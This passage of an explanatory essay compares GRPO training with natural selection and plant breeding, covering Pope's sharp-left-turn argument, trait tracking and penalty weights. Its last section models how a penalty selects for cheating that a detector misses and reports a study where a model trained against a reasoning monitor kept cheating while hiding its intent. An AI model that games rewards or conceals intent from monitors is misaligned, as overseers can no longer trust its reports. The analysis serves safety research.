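Organisms in a species have separate genomes, so a gene variant can spread among bean plants without changing the genes of plants that lack it. A GRPO update also changes answers to other prompts, because the policy uses one set of weights for all of them. A covariance measured on the training prompts can therefore miss a trait's rise on other prompts.

Evolution copies successful organisms with random errors, while GRPO computes how each weight affects the probability of the sampled answers. Sampling is still trial and error, but the update coordinates changes across the network. Drift also works differently in a language model because one lucky completion moves many weights together, which can shift several traits at once even when none of them has a systematic advantage.

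GRPO also lowers the probability of below-average answers. An organism's fitness can't be negative, and its failure to leave offspring doesn't make its relatives less fertile. A wrong completion gets a negative advantage, and the update can reduce the probability of similar completions, including correct ones that share most of its steps. The reweighting ratio is never negative, but its small-step approximation can be. In a group of 64 with one wrong answer, that answer's advantage is about −7.9. At a learning rate of 0.2, the approximation gives a ratio of −0.6, while the exponential formula gives 0.2.

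Developers watch the results and change the reward, which makes training more like breeding than natural selection. Any forecast for a whole run must include these changes. If developers revise the reward whenever a test detects a bad trait, the test becomes part of the selection pressure.

In sexual species, recombination gradually separates a useful gene variant from neutral neighbours that spread along with it. GRPO does not recombine completions, so if every correct answer the policy produces restates the question, correctness and restatement stay together until the policy happens to sample a correct answer without the restatement. The shared weights partly make up for this, since a model can combine skills from different tasks in a single completion.

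### When natural selection follows the gradient

Despite these differences, an idealized form of natural selection does climb the fitness gradient. Let a parent have two offspring, one identical to it and one with a small random change ε to its genome. If f is the fitness score, the mutant's advantage is about ε · ∇f, and its chance of becoming the next parent is about ½ + k ε · ∇f, where k measures the strength of selection. Averaged over mutations in every direction, the expected step is

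k v ∇f

where v is the variance of each component of ε. The sideways parts of the mutations cancel, leaving a step along the gradient.

The result requires a fixed fitness function, a genome of a fixed number of continuous values, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. It also requires that only one mutant compete at a time and that there be no recombination. A second version allows many mutations at once if recombination mixes the whole population thoroughly, which rules out separate species. Real evolution violates all these conditions to some degree.

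Even under these conditions, evolution matches gradient descent only in the average direction of its steps. The random part of each step has a different pattern from the noise in a training batch, and the step size can depend on the gradient in a different way. The population in the proof consists of alternative sets of weights, as in evolution strategies, whereas in the selection account of GRPO it consists of completions. The proof therefore supports a general comparison between evolution and gradient descent, but adds nothing to the Price equation for completions.

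### Pope's case against arguing from evolution

Some researchers argue that AI will take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly outrun the training process that produced them, as human abilities outran evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

Evolution adjusts genomes slowly, while each brain learns quickly during its lifetime and loses nearly everything it learned at death. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, progress became about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Developers train a network's weights directly and keep the result, so there is no comparable loss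 of learning for something like culture to prevent.

Pope makes a similar argument about people today, who pursue many things that do not increase their number of descendants. In machine-learning terms, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, because modern people did not grow up in the ancestral environment. Pope therefore rejects comparing modern people to a single model that behaved well in training and badly after deployment.

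The argument depends on how much of human ability comes from learning within a lifetime. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role. Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

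The selection equations apply to a training step regardless of what happened in human history, but the points above do limit the use of biological examples. Foxes with floppy ears can suggest a hypothesis about correlated traits in language models, but evidence for it has to come from language models.

### Tracking traits during a run

Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits alongside reward throughout training, instead of testing only the finished model. Before training, a developer can sample several completions per prompt, score them for a list of traits and calculate each trait's covariance with reward within prompts. This adds little work, because the completions have to be scored for reward anyway. If the trait matters on other prompts, the gradient forecast is a better guide because it includes effects through shared weights.

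The two template policies show that a single measurement before training is not enough. In the experiments with hints, runs that differed only in their random seed also ended in opposite behaviour. Measurements should probably be most frequent at the start, because the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked changed mostly within about five updates. Trait Selection Decomposition could then help identify which training pressure is responsible for a change.

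Rare traits are hard to forecast. A behaviour that appears in one completion in a thousand has only a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 512, yet Zhang found that training can make such a behaviour common. Developers can search for rare traits with prompts designed to elicit them, but they can only track traits they have thought to look for.

### Penalties and the breeder's selection index

With the penalty that Soubki and colleagues suggest for an unwanted trait, the program trains on

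reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They did not test this, but the replicator equation with raw rewards gives the immediate effect. The trait changes at the rate Cov(R, s) − λ Var(s), so it stops rising when λ = Cov(R, s)/Var(s). For the eight answers that value is 0.4, and the penalty slows the improvement in correctness by 20%.

The balance lasts only an instant. Both correct answers restate the question, so as they become more common, the covariance grows and the trait starts to rise again. With λ fixed at 0.4, the policy still ends up restating the question every time. Raising λ continually could hold the trait at its initial frequency of 62.5%, but the success rate could then never exceed that. A penalty works well only if the policy sometimes produces good answers without the trait.

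Breeders met the same problem long before. A *selection index* combines several traits into one score for each plant or animal, and the breeder keeps those with the highest scores. Fairfield Smith worked out the best weights for plants in 1936, and Hazel did so for livestock in 1943:

b = P⁻¹Ga

Here a lists the value of one unit of each trait, b lists the weights in the index, and P and G are the measured and genetic covariance matrices from before. Because the weights also depend on P and G, a trait's weight generally differs from its value to the breeder.

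The bean plants show why G matters. Suppose the breeder wants to stop the loss of bean weight that came with selecting for height. In the table, the strength of selection stays the same and only the score changes.

| Score for each plant | Change in offspring height | Change in weight of 100 beans |
|---|---|---|
| Height | +4.0 cm | −0.8 g |
| Height + 0.8 × bean weight | +2.9 cm | 0 |
| Height − 0.6 × bean weight | +4.6 cm | −1.5 g |

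A breeder who looks only at the chosen parents would make the mistake of using the last score. The parents' beans are heavier than average, so subtracting bean weight seems to restore the balance. It does so among the parents but nearly doubles the loss among their offspring.

A developer can make the same mistake by setting the penalty weight λ from the covariance in a batch of completions. If g is the update direction for reward and h is the direction that rewarding the trait would give, a small step of size η changes the trait T on any chosen set of prompts by η ∇T · (g − λh). This change is zero when λ = (∇T · g)/(∇T · h). In Lin and colleagues' mathematics runs, answer length covaried negatively with reward but still rose, so a developer relying on the batch covariance would have wrongly concluded that no penalty was needed.

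### Selection for traits that evade the detector

A penalty depends on the detector's score, not on the trait, so completions with the trait that the detector misses keep their full reward. Suppose a policy cheats in 20% of its answers and a detector catches 95% of these. Honest answers earn 0.5, undetected cheating earns 1, and detected cheating earns 0 after the penalty. Under the replicator equation with raw rewards, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, the policy changes as follows.

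| Time | Detected cheating | Undetected cheating | All cheating | All cheating without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 8.2% | 11% | 65% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 40% | 41% | 93% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 83% | 83% | 99% |

The penalty works at first and delays the spread of cheating throughout. But the detector's reading keeps falling while actual cheating rises from 11% to 83%, so a developer who relied on that reading would think the problem was solved. This happens because undetected cheating has the highest reward, even if the policy has no intention to deceive. The outcome would be different if honest answers improved enough to earn as much.

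Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat. Including this monitor's verdict in the reward reduced cheating when training pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the model continued to cheat at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

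Detectors that read a network's internal activations don't rely on what the model writes, and Soubki and colleagues suggest them as an additional check. These detectors can also fail, because training can change the activations for the same text, as it did with feature 27505 even without a penalty. A developer who puts one detector into the reward therefore needs a separate measure of the trait that is not used in training, preferably one that makes different mistakes, and needs to recheck that measure against actual behaviour as the model changes.
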